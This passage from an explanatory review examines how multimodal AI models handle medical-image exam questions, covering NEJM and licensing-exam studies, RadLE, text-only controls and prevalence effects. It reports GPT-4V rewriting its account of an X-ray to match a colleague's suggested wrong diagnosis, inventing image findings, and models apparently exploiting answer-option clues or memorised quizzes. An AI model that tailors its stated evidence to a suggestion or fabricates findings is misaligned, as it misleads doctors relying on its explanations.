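GPT-4V's score is much higher than the 63 per cent that Buckley and colleagues found, but close to their 79 per cent for questions published between 2018 and April 2023. The choice of recent questions, which have longer texts, probably explains most of the gap.

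The physicians set a higher standard than the journal's readers, though their 77.8 per cent accuracy combines the results of nine people who each answered only questions in their own field. Jin and colleagues call the model's accuracy comparable to the physicians'. When the physicians could use reference sources, as doctors normally can at work, they were far more accurate than the model.

### Whether the model could have helped the physicians

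The study also reports that GPT-4V correctly answered 36 (78 per cent) of the 46 questions that the physicians got wrong from memory. It must have answered 133 (83 per cent) of the other 161 correctly, so its accuracy depended little on whether a specialist had found the question difficult. In one case every human answer was wrong, but GPT-4V recognised an ulcer on the tongue as a rare complication of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries.

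The physicians missed ten questions when they used reference sources. GPT-4V got seven of those right, and both missed the other three. Jin and colleagues see this as a promising synergy, but getting the other 204 questions right would require always choosing the correct answer when the physician and the model disagreed. GPT-4V missed 35 questions that the physicians had answered correctly, so in the 42 cases where exactly one side was right, it was the physician five times out of six. A physician who always deferred to the model would have dropped from 197 correct answers to 169. The physician would have to know when to switch to the model's answer to gain from it, and an accurate rationale would be one of the few clues available.

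### Flaws behind correct answers

The nine physicians then graded each section of GPT-4V's responses as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with the journal's official answer and explanation available to them. A correct image description had to identify every key feature relevant to the question. A partially correct one could miss minor details, and an incorrect one missed a key feature, misread the image or included something that was not there.

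Among GPT-4V's 169 correct answers, they found the following flaws. The counts are worked out from the published percentages.

| Section of the rationale | Correct answers with a flaw | Per cent of 169 |
|---|---|---|
| Image description | 46 | 27.2 |
| Medical knowledge | 15 | 8.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 21 | 12.4 |
| At least one of the three | 60 | 35.5 |

That leaves 109 answers that were correct and had no flaw in the explanation:

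share correct and soundly explained = 0.816 × (1 − 0.355) ≈ 0.53

GPT-4V chose the right option for about four in five questions, but it supported the right option with a sound explanation for only about half of all questions. The second figure is not comparable with the physicians' 77.8 per cent, because nobody graded the physicians' reasoning, and they may also have got some answers right for poor reasons. Jin and colleagues plan to examine this in future work.

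The flaws varied in seriousness. In one case, GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis, a severe form of syphilis, but did not recognise that two skin lesions seen from different angles had the same cause. A doctor could overlook that and still treat the patient properly. In another case, the patient's pupils reacted to near objects but not to light. The model chose the right diagnosis but gave no sound reason to exclude Argyll Robertson pupil, which produces the same sign but has a very different cause. This flaw is more serious because the point of the question was to tell the two conditions apart. The model also described three CT images in a question that had two.

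### How far two graders agree

One physician graded each question, so the count of flaws depends on individual judgement. To measure how much, Jin and colleagues had further physicians grade the 34 cases in general internal medicine and calculated Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance that Zhou and colleagues also used:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same proportion of good and bad grades but handed them out at random. Suppose two graders assess 100 image descriptions as sound or flawed:

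| | Second grader: sound | Second grader: flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: sound | 59 | 11 | 70 |
| First grader: flawed | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 78 of the 100 cases. By chance, both would say "sound" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of cases and "flawed" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent, so they would agree in 58 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.48, which means the graders achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

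The actual kappa for image descriptions was 0.470, close to the value in this invented example. It was 0.562 for medical knowledge and 0.698 for reasoning. Agreement was lowest for image descriptions, where the graders found the most flaws. In the example, the second grader confirms only 19 of the first grader's 30 flaws, so another grader could well have passed a particular description that was marked as flawed. The overall rate of flaws is more stable, as both graders put it at 30 per cent. It would shift if one grader were consistently stricter, and readers cannot tell the direction from kappa alone.

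Across the nine specialties, the physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws in GPT-4V's correct answers, with a rank correlation of 0.917. Jin and colleagues suggest that the ability to find flaws may go with the ability to answer the questions. If so, the weaker graders missed some flaws, and the 35.5 per cent figure is too low. But each specialty had only one grader, so there are only nine data points, and differences between graders can't be separated from differences between types of image, such as skin photographs and heart scans. One grader found no flaws in correct answers, which could mean that the explanations were good or that the grader was lenient.

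### From "outperforms" to "comparable"

The study's conclusion changed as Jin and colleagues added questions. In a version they posted in January 2024, with 100 questions, GPT-4V scored 88.0 per cent and the physicians 77.0 per cent, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.034). They wrote in the abstract that the model outperformed human physicians. GPT-4V gave a flawed rationale for 24 of its 88 correct answers (27.3 per cent).

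The team then added 107 questions. Assuming the results for the first 100 stayed the same, GPT-4V got 81 of the new ones right (76 per cent) and the physicians 84 (79 per cent), so the model's lead came entirely from the first batch. The team tested GPT-4V on the new questions five months after the first 100, so the model may have changed too.

Because GPT-4V and the physicians answered the same 207 questions, the fairest comparison uses only those that one answered correctly and the other did not. GPT-4V was right on 36 of these and the physicians, working from memory, on 28. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a third of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 4 points in the physicians' favour to 11 in the model's. The result is therefore consistent with either a modest advantage or a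 small disadvantage for GPT-4V, so "comparable" is a fair description.

In both the early version, with 100 questions, and the published version, with 207, a substantial minority of the correct answers came with a faulty explanation. This result is more important than the accuracy scores, for which the published version is the better guide.

### Explanations of licensing-exam answers

A second group, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), checked GPT-4V's explanations on exam questions. Their paper, *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions*, used 227 multiple-choice questions with images: 51 from sample papers for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), 26 from a practice exam for radiologists and 150 from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank for medical students.

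The abstract gives accuracies of 84 to 89 per cent for the three steps of the licensing exam, but each step had fewer than 20 questions with images. GPT-4V correctly answered 95 of the 150 image questions from AMBOSS (63 per cent), which still placed it between the 72nd and 80th percentiles of students using the question bank.

For the AMBOSS questions, a doctor with 35 years of experience, a nurse and a third-year medical student compared GPT-4V's explanations with those written by AMBOSS's physicians. The three did not know which explanations were GPT-4V's or whether its answers were correct.

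| GPT-4V's answer | Preferred the expert's explanation | No preference | Preferred GPT-4V's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (95) | 19 | 61 | 15 |
| Incorrect (55) | 47 | 8 | 0 |

When GPT-4V was right, raters preferred its explanations almost as often as the experts'. This looks more favourable than the physicians' verdict on the NEJM questions, but the two studies measured different things. An explanation can misdescribe part of an image and still read as well as the expert's, particularly to a rater without the answer key. Raters preferred the experts' explanations when GPT-4V was wrong, but this preference is less informative because the two texts argued for different answers. A rater who knew the right answer could choose on that basis alone.

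Yang and colleagues counted specific errors only in the explanations of the 55 wrong answers. They found a misunderstanding of the image in 42, a reasoning error in 25 and invented information in 10. Because there is no such count for the correct answers, these results can't be used to check the 35.5 per cent from the NEJM quiz, but images were the weakest part in both studies. In an earlier step, the raters had judged that 51 of the 55 wrong answers came with an interpretation of the image sufficient to support the model's choice. A detailed account of the image therefore didn't show that GPT-4V had read it correctly.

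Yang and colleagues report that the student agreed with the doctor on 95 per cent of ratings and with the nurse on 86 per cent. These percentages are not corrected for chance. If two raters each say yes 90 per cent of the time, they will agree on 82 per cent of cases by chance, and an observed agreement of 86 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.22.

AMBOSS also supplies a hint for each question, typically a short description of the image. With hints, GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 63 to 86 per cent. The paper reports that 22 of the 55 wrong answers became correct, but its scores by exam step imply a net gain of 34, which means at least 34 wrong answers were corrected. On either figure, a good description in words helped GPT-4V correct many answers it had got wrong with the image alone. Some of the gain may instead have come from the way AMBOSS writes hints to steer students towards the answer,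 although the researchers checked that none gave it away.

The group also tried GPT-4V as a consultant on one published case, a 45-year-old woman with high blood pressure and confusion. The model's first reply about her CT scan was irrelevant, and the physician needed five more prompts to get a list of possible diagnoses. One prompt named Cushing's syndrome, a hormonal disorder, and asked how to find its source. The physician also pointed to a specific area of the scan. These hints supplied much of the answer, as did the question about distorted breast tissue in Wu and colleagues' study.

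### Does the rationale show how the model reached its answer?

Both studies graded what GPT-4V wrote. That is the right thing to grade for a doctor who reads the explanation, because a false statement about a scan can mislead the doctor regardless of how the model produced it. It is less clear whether the written reasons determined the answer. A model might choose an option based on the patient's history and then write a plausible description of the image to match.

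There are reasons to take the rationales seriously. Each word a language model generates depends on the words before it, and Jin and colleagues' prompt put the description before the answer, so the description could influence the choice. Yang and colleagues offer a more direct test, using a question in which the patient's symptoms fitted either pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. GPT-4V chose lung damage from a clot and cited Hampton's hump, a wedge-shaped shadow on the X-ray. When the researchers removed the X-ray, it switched to pneumonia, so its first answer had depended on the image, as its explanation said.

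There is more evidence that GPT-4V's image descriptions did not determine its answers. If they had, flawed descriptions should usually have led to wrong answers, but 46 of its correct NEJM answers followed a flawed description. Some of those flaws were too small to matter. In other cases, the model may have relied on the text or eliminated the other options, without using the description.

Buckley and colleagues found that GPT-4V could change its description of an image to suit a conclusion. They took the 348 NEJM questions that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone and added a sentence in which an "esteemed colleague" suggested a wrong diagnosis. They tried all four wrong options for each question, for a total of 1,392 trials. The model kept the right answer in 27 per cent of them and switched to the colleague's in 68 per cent. Accuracy would have dropped somewhat anyway,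 because GPT-4V's answers vary between attempts and the team had selected questions it got right. But random variation would not favour the suggested option so heavily.

One of these cases is a chest X-ray of a 23-year-old man after a car crash. The correct answer is pneumothorax, which 55 per cent of readers chose. GPT-4V Turbo's account of the X-ray changed with the colleague's suggestion:

| Suggested diagnosis | What GPT-4V Turbo wrote about the X-ray |
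|---|---|
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the main artery) | A widened mediastinum, and no obvious sign of pneumothorax |
| Cardiac rupture | No classic signs of it, but the history still pointed that way |
| Diaphragmatic rupture | Disruption around the left side of the diaphragm |
| Vertebral fractures | Irregular vertebrae |

GPT-4V chose the suggested diagnosis every time. The X-ray was the same in all four trials, so the differences between the descriptions can't have come from the image. Anyone who read only one description would have thought it was based on what the X-ray showed.

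The model did not always accept wrong suggestions. When shown a photograph of Becker's naevus, a dark and hairy patch of skin, it rejected all four wrong suggestions and cited the colour and the hair each time. That consistency is better evidence that the description came from the image than its accuracy alone would be. The model may recognise a conspicuous patch of skin more easily than a collapsed lung, but two cases are not enough to establish that.

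The team also replaced the colleague's sentence with an invented patient history that strongly suggested the wrong disease, and accuracy fell to 7 per cent. This is weaker evidence of a flaw in the model, because a good doctor would also give weight to a detailed history. The model would be at fault if it described the image as though it matched the history.

These experiments tell us more about the model's reasons than grading a finished explanation does, because they change one input and show whether the answer and the explanation change too. The favourable evidence of this kind comes from a single X-ray of a blood clot. Yang and colleagues' raters judged that the model's image interpretation supported its choice in 80 of the 95 correct AMBOSS answers. Removing the image from all 80 questions would have shown how many of those answers depended on it.

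## Scans from hospital practice and hard teaching cases

A hospital archive holds every scan its doctors ordered, whereas a journal picks its quiz images because they are instructive. Most archived scans are never published, so a test built from them carries little risk of leakage. *Revolution or risk?* (Huppertz, Siepmann and colleagues, 2024) used 206 imaging studies from the archive of the university hospital in Aachen, Germany: 60 radiographs, 60 CT scans, 60 MRI scans and 26 angiographies (X-ray images of blood vessels).

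Four radiologists hand-picked the sample, searching the archive for studies with unequivocal findings and discarding any with contradictory evidence. Their reference standard combined their own reading with the original report, the patient's other clinical findings and later scans. They exported one 512 by 512 pixel image from each study that clearly showed the finding.

The group gave ChatGPT each image twice, in separate chats. The first time, they sent only the image and asked for the most likely diagnosis. The second time, they added the type of image and the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and later asked for other plausible diagnoses. GPT-4V at first refused to give a diagnosis in 116 of the 412 conversations, but it always gave one once they insisted.

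| Correct diagnoses | Image alone | With history, first answer | With history, any answer listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs | 10 of 60 (17%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 37 of 60 (62%) |
| CT | 2 of 60 (3%) | 17 of 60 (28%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| MRI | 2 of 60 (3%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 38 of 60 (63%) |
| Angiography | 3 of 26 (12%) | 16 of 26 (62%) | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| All | 17 of 206 (8%) | 60 of 206 (29%) | 131 of 206 (64%) |

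The testers did not ask for alternatives when they sent the image alone, so the rise from 8 to 29 per cent is the fair measure of what the history added. The marking may partly explain the high score for angiography. Huppertz and colleagues accepted "peripheral artery disease" when the exact answer was a narrowed artery in the thigh, and a patient's complaint of leg pain could suggest that broader answer without the image.

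A history can help a reader by directing attention to the right part of the image or by giving away the diagnosis. To find out which had happened, the group took 47 images that GPT-4V had diagnosed correctly only with the history, and replaced each with a normal image of the same kind while keeping the history. GPT-4V recognised only four of the 47 replacements as normal. Asking for "the most likely diagnosis" encourages the model to name a disease, which may explain some of the errors, but a model that relied on the image should have recognised far more of them as normal.

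The patient's history could also mislead GPT-4V. It correctly diagnosed a dislocated shoulder in a 58-year-old man from the image alone, but changed its answer to a pinched tendon when the testers added that he had shoulder pain.

### Invented findings

In 93 per cent of the conversations with a history, the radiologists judged that the finding GPT-4V cited was a plausible reason for its diagnosis. But across all 412 responses, only 39 per cent described findings that were visible in the image. The radiologists counted 258 invented findings, 33 of which were impossible for the image, as a broken wrist would be in a chest X-ray.

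GPT-4V also mistook the modality or the body part 65 times. In one case, it identified a normal CT image of a 30-year-old woman as an X-ray of a foot with a bunion. When the testers told it the image was a CT, it described a CT of a foot with a bony growth.

Mistakes of this kind fell from 56 without the history to 9 with it. But the longer prompt named the modality, and the complaint often pointed to the body part, so the drop is poor evidence that the model read the images better. Invented findings fell much less, from 142 to 116.

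The model usually rated its certainty between 4 and 8 out of 10, but these ratings had no significant relationship with accuracy. Even when it gave a rating of 8, fewer than half of its diagnoses were right.

### The effect of choosing clear findings

Including only unequivocal findings makes the reference standard more reliable, but it also makes the test easier. Suppose an archive has equal numbers of obvious and subtle fractures, and a model finds 80 per cent of the obvious ones and 30 per cent of the subtle ones. Its sensitivity across the archive is 55 per cent, but it would score 80 per cent on a test that excluded the subtle fractures. Choosing the best slice from a CT scan has a similar effect.

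Huppertz and colleagues therefore expect GPT-4V to do worse in ordinary practice, which makes its low scores here stronger evidence of weakness. However, a reader given a single small image cannot check neighbouring slices or earlier scans. The group did not ask other radiologists to diagnose the same images without that material, so it is unknown how hard the task is for a person.

*Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same department, tested seven newer models on 180 radiographs, CT scans and MRI scans, again with one decisive image per case. The tests ran between December 2024 and March 2025. Gemini 2.0 did best, diagnosing 22 per cent of cases from the image alone and 36 per cent with the history. GPT-4o diagnosed 13 and 33 per cent. In the earlier study, GPT-4V diagnosed 8 and 24 per cent on the same three modalities.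 Across all seven newer models, 74 per cent of responses contained an invented finding.

### Teaching cases with and without images

At about the same time as the first Aachen test, another group reached a much more favourable verdict on GPT-4V. In *Integrating Text and Image Analysis*, Busch, Han and colleagues (2024) used 207 cases with 1,312 images from the RSNA Case Collection, a teaching resource for RSNA members. They gave GPT-4V each patient's history and images, and gave text-only GPT-4 just the history.

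| Correct, per cent | GPT-4, history only | GPT-4V, history and images |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis | 18 | 27 |
| First diagnosis or one of two alternatives | 28 | 35 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 47 | 64 |

GPT-4V's first diagnosis was right in 27 per cent of these cases, almost the same as the 29 per cent in Aachen. Huppertz and colleagues conclude that the model cannot reliably interpret radiological images, whereas Busch and colleagues write that it has potential to detect disease in them. Both conclusions can be true, because Huppertz and colleagues compared the model's answers with the correct diagnosis, while Busch and colleagues compared its performance with that of a model that had no images.

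The scores that include alternative diagnoses look further apart, at 64 per cent in Aachen and 35 per cent in the study by Busch and colleagues. But Busch and colleagues allowed only two alternatives, while the Aachen prompt set no limit, and a longer list is more likely to include the right disease.

The comparison with GPT-4 is also flawed because Busch and colleagues told only GPT-4V to reason step by step. That instruction helped GPT-4V with text-only questions in Klochko's study, so it could account for part of the gain that Busch and colleagues attribute to the images. Running GPT-4V with the same prompt and no images would have separated the two effects.

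The scoring rule may have widened the gap too. The team asked each question three times and gave credit if the model was right at least twice. If a model has a probability *p* of being right on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting credit is

3p² − 2p³

This rule lowers scores below 50 per cent and raises those above it. Scores of 47 and 64 per cent under the rule would correspond to about 48 and 60 per cent on single attempts, a gap of 12 points instead of 17. Repeated answers to the same question tend to be alike, so the rule's real effect was probably smaller.

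GPT-4V did worse than GPT-4 in one specialty, heart imaging, where it scored 36 per cent against 57, a difference of three cases out of 14. Busch and colleagues also note that the images in the collection were meant to highlight the disease.

### Radiology's Last Exam

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Ashoka University in India, presents a test designed to be hard for both people and models. The group collected cases from radiologists and trainees at several institutions, and two experienced radiologists chose 50: 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 radiographs. Each case is one image with no history, and the image alone must be enough for a single definite diagnosis.

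Every reader had to name the most specific diagnosis. An exact match earned one point, a partly correct answer half a point and a wrong answer nothing. The group ran each model three times through the model's public website and averaged the scores.

| | Score, per cent | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists | 83 | 75–90 |
| Four trainees | 45 | 39–52 |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 20–42 |
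| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 19–39 |
| o3 | 23 | 14–33 |
| Grok-4 | 12 | 6–19 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 0–3 |

Longer reasoning hardly improved GPT-5's score. When Datta and colleagues ran the model through the API, it scored 25 per cent at low effort and 26 per cent at high effort, although the average time per answer rose from 10 to 66 seconds. This suggests that the model was failing to detect the abnormality, since longer reasoning cannot recover a finding missed at the start. One image showed a ureterocele, a ballooning of the tube from the kidney where it enters the bladder. GPT-5 missed it, reported cysts in normal kidneys, and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease.

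The three runs also give a measure of repeatability. GPT-5 had an average weighted kappa of 0.64 between runs. Claude Opus 4.1 had a kappa of about zero, which Datta and colleagues call poor reproducibility. But kappa is uninformative when almost all the marks are the same, as they are for a model that scores 1 per cent and so gets nearly every case wrong in every run.

The radiologists' large lead on RadLE comes partly from its design. Datta and colleagues wanted cases that separate experts from novices, and experienced radiologists chose them. They acknowledge that the set does not represent routine work. RadLE also gives models no written history or answer options, whereas the NEJM quiz, on which GPT-4V scored about as well as physicians, provided a history and five options.

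The trainees' overall score is uncertain. Datta and colleagues report it as 45 per cent, but they also report scores of 57 per cent on CT, 58 on MRI and 53 on radiographs. An average can't be lower than every score it combines, and these three combine to about 56 per cent.

That discrepancy matters for the group's next result. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (November 2025), Datta and colleagues report that the model scored 51 per cent on the same 50 cases through Google's web interface. Three runs through the API earned 29.5, 26 and 30 points, an average of 57 per cent. Both results beat a trainee score of 45 per cent, but if the trainees really scored 56 per cent, Gemini 3.0 Pro only roughly matched them. Either way, it nearly doubled GPT-5's score within about three months.

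### Where current models stand

The newest results come from RadLE 2.0, a second version of the exam with 200 cases and 16 models. Models must give a confidence rating with each diagnosis and may answer "I don't know", according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. A correct answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

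The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. A model that is right with probability *p* and always claims full confidence can therefore expect, per case,

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

This is positive only if the model is right more than half the time. Suppose one model answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right. It scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. A second model also gets 120 right but answers "I don't know" on 60 of the 80 cases the first got wrong. It scores 1,200 − 200 = 1,000.

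The radiologists still led in 2026 on the measure that penalises confident mistakes, scoring 988.7 against 758 for the best model, Claude Fable 5. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro was the best model and almost matched the radiologists. Open-weight models and those built for medicine did much worse, often because they attempted nearly every case and were confident in wrong answers.

Gemini 3 Pro's results suggest that the two exams should not be read as a single record of progress. It trailed the radiologists by at least 26 points on the first set and by very little on the second. Since the model's name is the same, much of that change probably comes from the new cases, the new panel of radiologists or the scoring. OpenAI has since released a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, its model near the top, so the ranking may already be out of date.

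### How common the disease is

Even when a model's sensitivity and specificity are known, its reliability depends on how many of the patients have something wrong. Almost all do in a teaching collection such as the Radiopaedia cases, but very few do in a screening programme. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in each setting, for a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 80 per cent.

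| | 90 per cent abnormal | 5 per cent abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal, model answers yes | 720 | 40 |
| Healthy, model answers yes | 20 | 190 |
| Abnormal, model answers no | 180 | 10 |
| Healthy, model answers no | 80 | 760 |
| Share of yes answers that are right | 97% | 17% |
| Share of no answers that are right | 31% | 99% |

The share of yes answers that are right is the positive predictive value (PPV). With *f* as the proportion of patients who have the disease,

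PPV = sensitivity × f / [sensitivity × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f)]

In the teaching collection, a doctor can trust a positive answer but should disregard a negative one. In the screening programme, five out of six positive answers are false alarms, a problem that a test made up only of abnormal cases would not reveal.

Serious conditions can appear in far fewer than 5 per cent of scans. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) used a specialised model to flag unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention. They ran it on 97,651 radiographs as they came in over 80 days at a 12-hospital system in the United States. Only 33 radiographs, about one in 3,000, showed such a case. The model raised 78 flags and caught 24 of the 33, a sensitivity of 73 per cent. Its specificity was 99.9 per cent, yet only 31 per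 cent of its flags were for these urgent cases. With a specificity of 80 per cent, it would have raised about 19,500 false alarms, or more than 240 a day.

The nine misses are also relevant to the choice of cases in Aachen. Radiologists had described eight of them as small, suspected or uncertain, so a test restricted to unequivocal findings would probably have left out several and measured a higher sensitivity for the system.

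### Doctors using the model at work

All the scores so far come from models working alone. In a hospital, a radiologist who checks a model's draft might correct its mistakes or overlook them, and checking might take longer than writing a report from scratch. Measuring these effects requires studying radiologists during their normal work.

Huang and colleagues measured how draft reports from the same specialised model affected documentation time. They compared 11,980 radiographs that radiologists read using a draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had read before they began using drafts. Average documentation time fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5 per cent, though given the margin of error the true saving could be anywhere from 8 to 51 seconds. Colleagues who did not use the drafts showed no change in speed over the same period, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation. But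 the study was not randomised, and radiologists may have chosen to use drafts for simpler examinations.

Other radiologists then rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. The rate of later corrections was also unchanged, at 17 reports with drafts and 16 without. Radiologists had edited the drafts heavily, typically making word changes equal to 31 per cent of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63 per cent for other radiographs. An automatic score for the drafts would therefore have been a poor guide to the reports that other doctors received.

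A weakness of this design is that the reports with and without drafts concern different patients. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a study without this weakness, in which two junior radiologists independently read each patient's images, one with an AI draft and one without. Reports written with a draft scored an average of 4.36 for quality, compared with 4.12 for the others. A senior radiologist revised every report before the hospital used it, so the difference in the juniors' scores may have had little effect on patients.

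It is harder to establish whether AI improves patients' health. Huang and colleagues describe a patient whom an emergency department sent home after a first reading missed a large collapsed lung, then called back six hours later. Their AI system typically raised an alert within 24 seconds of an examination, but no one was shown the alerts during the trial. The study therefore could not test whether doctors would have acted on them, or whether patients would have fared better if they had.

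## Answering without the image

A correct answer about a scan is evidence that a model can read scans only if the model needed the scan to answer. Testers can check this with a text-only control, asking the same questions without the images. When Buckley and colleagues did this with the NEJM quiz, GPT-4V Turbo's score fell only from 63 to 48 per cent, so the text and some lucky guesses could account for most of the original score.

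### A licensing exam with and without pictures

Nakao, Miki and colleagues (2024) ran this control in *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination*, using 108 questions from the February 2023 exam. Each question came with an image, such as a photograph of a lesion, an X-ray, an ECG or a graph, and five options, usually with one correct. The team entered every question into ChatGPT twice, in separate chats, once with the image and once without. The questions are unlikely to have been in the training data, because ChatGPT gave January 2022 as its end date, a year before the exam.

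GPT-4V answered 73 questions correctly with the images (68 per cent) and 78 without them (72 per cent). The exam's pass mark is about 75 per cent, so the model came close to it on image questions even without the images.

| | Right with image | Wrong with image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without image | 66 | 12 | 78 |
| Wrong without image | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| Total | 73 | 35 | 108 |

Only the 19 questions on which the result changed can show an effect of the images. Nakao and colleagues used the exact McNemar test, which gives the probability that 19 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 7:

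p = 2 × [C(19,0) + C(19,1) + … + C(19,7)] / 2¹⁹ ≈ 0.36

Here C(19, *m*) is the number of ways to get *m* heads in 19 tosses. A split like this is not unusual for a fair coin, so the test detected no effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from about 12 points lower with the images to 3 points higher, so a large benefit from the images is unlikely on questions of this kind.

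Nakao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V cannot effectively interpret medical images. But GPT-4V had little opportunity to show otherwise, since it answered 78 of the 108 questions correctly without the images. Of the 30 it missed, it got 7 right when given the image, or 23 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The team reviewed those seven answers and found only two in which GPT-4V had read the image correctly and used it as a critical clue. They also reviewed the 12 questions that it got wrong only with the image, and found a wrong or inadequate reading of the image in four.

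Many of the other changes may have been random, because ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question and the team asked each version only once. Asking the text-only version twice would have shown how many answers change when the input stays the same.

In 98 of the exam questions, the text described a patient's history and test results, and GPT-4V scored 78 per cent on these without the image. The other ten had only a sentence or two of text, and GPT-4V got two right without the image and three with it. Ten questions are too few for a firm estimate, but these were the ones that depended most on the image.

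### Journal quizzes with parts removed or changed

In September 2025, researchers published stress tests of newer models, including GPT-5. They first removed the images from 743 NEJM quiz questions and 1,141 questions from JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association.

| Per cent correct | NEJM, with image | NEJM, text only | JAMA, with image | JAMA, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
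| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

GPT-5 lost 13 points on the NEJM questions but fewer than 4 on those from JAMA. This fits the views of the clinicians who rated the benchmarks. They considered the JAMA questions mostly solvable from the text, and the NEJM questions highly demanding in both reasoning and vision. A score of 87 per cent on JAMA is therefore weak evidence of the ability to read images, even though every question has one.

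The researchers then picked 175 NEJM questions that people judged impossible to answer without the picture. GPT-5 got 66.3 per cent of these right with the image and 37.7 per cent without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored almost the same as GPT-5 without the image. GPT-5's text-only score amounts to 66 right answers, which is too far above the 35 expected from guessing among five options to be luck.

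Two explanations remain. The wording of the questions and options may contain clues that the people who chose the questions did not notice. Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data, since the quiz is public. Changing the options was a way to look for such shortcuts.

When the researchers reordered the answer options, GPT-5's text-only score dropped from 37.7 to 32.0 per cent. They took this as a sign that the model had relied on the position of the answers. But the drop was ten questions, and GPT-5's score with the images rose by eight questions after the same reordering, which should have made no difference. o4-mini's text-only score did not change. Position may have helped a little, but differences this small could also be noise.

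Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. The right answer stayed in the list each time, and the researchers judged the new wrong options plausible.

| Wrong options replaced | GPT-5, text only | GPT-5, with image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Without the image, GPT-5 fell exactly to chance, so its earlier advantage must have depended on the original options. Perhaps the journal's wrong answers were less likely diagnoses than the right one, and a well-informed guesser could rule some out. GPT-5 may also have memorised the quiz. When a question says little more than "What is the diagnosis?", only the list of options identifies it, so a model that had memorised the quiz would no longer be able to identify the question once the list changed.

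With the image, the score rose by almost 25 points. The researchers suggest that the models relied more on vision once the text contained fewer clues. A simpler explanation is that an editor chooses wrong options that could be mistaken for the condition pictured, and the replacements resembled it less. A model that can tell a rash from a tumour but not one rash from another would score higher with the replacements. If so, the 91 per cent score reflects how easy the new options were.

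In another version, the researchers replaced one wrong option with "unknown". GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini all got more questions right than before, even though "unknown" would have been a reasonable choice for a model with no image. They apparently ruled it out. Eliminating one of five options raises a random guesser's score from 20 to 25 per cent.

For the last change, the researchers replaced the picture with one that supported a different option and left the text alone. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3 per cent on the original items to 51.7 per cent. The researchers count the drop as a failure to follow the new image, which makes sense only if the newly supported option was now the right answer. If so, GPT-5 still followed the new picture about half the time, far more than chance. The text had also been written for another patient, so the history could conflict with the new picture.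 Swapping radiographs in questions that contain no history would avoid this problem.

### When declining is the right response

Without the images, GPT-4o got only 6 of the 175 questions right (3.4 per cent), while random guessing would get about 35. Ignorance alone can't explain a score that far below chance. GPT-4o often declined to choose an option because the image was missing, and the scoring counted each refusal as an error. If its answers were only as accurate as random guesses, it answered about 30 questions and declined about 145.

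When neither model receives the image, GPT-5 scores 34 points higher than GPT-4o on plain diagnostic accuracy. But GPT-4o would be more useful to a doctor whose upload had failed, because its response would indicate that the image was missing.

Refusals also distort the size of the drop. Without the images, GPT-4o lost 30 points on the NEJM questions and GPT-5 lost 13, but an unknown part of GPT-4o's loss came from refusing to guess. Its larger drop therefore doesn't show that it made more use of the images. On the JAMA questions, where the text was usually sufficient, GPT-4o lost only one point.

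The researchers combined five of their tests into a robustness score. The first part goes down when a model loses accuracy without the images. On average across the two journals, weighted by number of questions, GPT-4o lost about 12 points and GPT-5 about 7.5, so GPT-5 counts as more robust on this part. But a model that relies on images should do worse without them, and the researchers themselves treated a high text-only score on the 175 questions as a fault.

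A scoring rule can remove the reward for blind guessing. With *k* options, a tester can give one point for a right answer, nothing for a refusal and a penalty of 1/(*k* − 1) for a wrong answer. A random guesser then expects

1/k − (1 − 1/k) × 1/(k − 1) = 0

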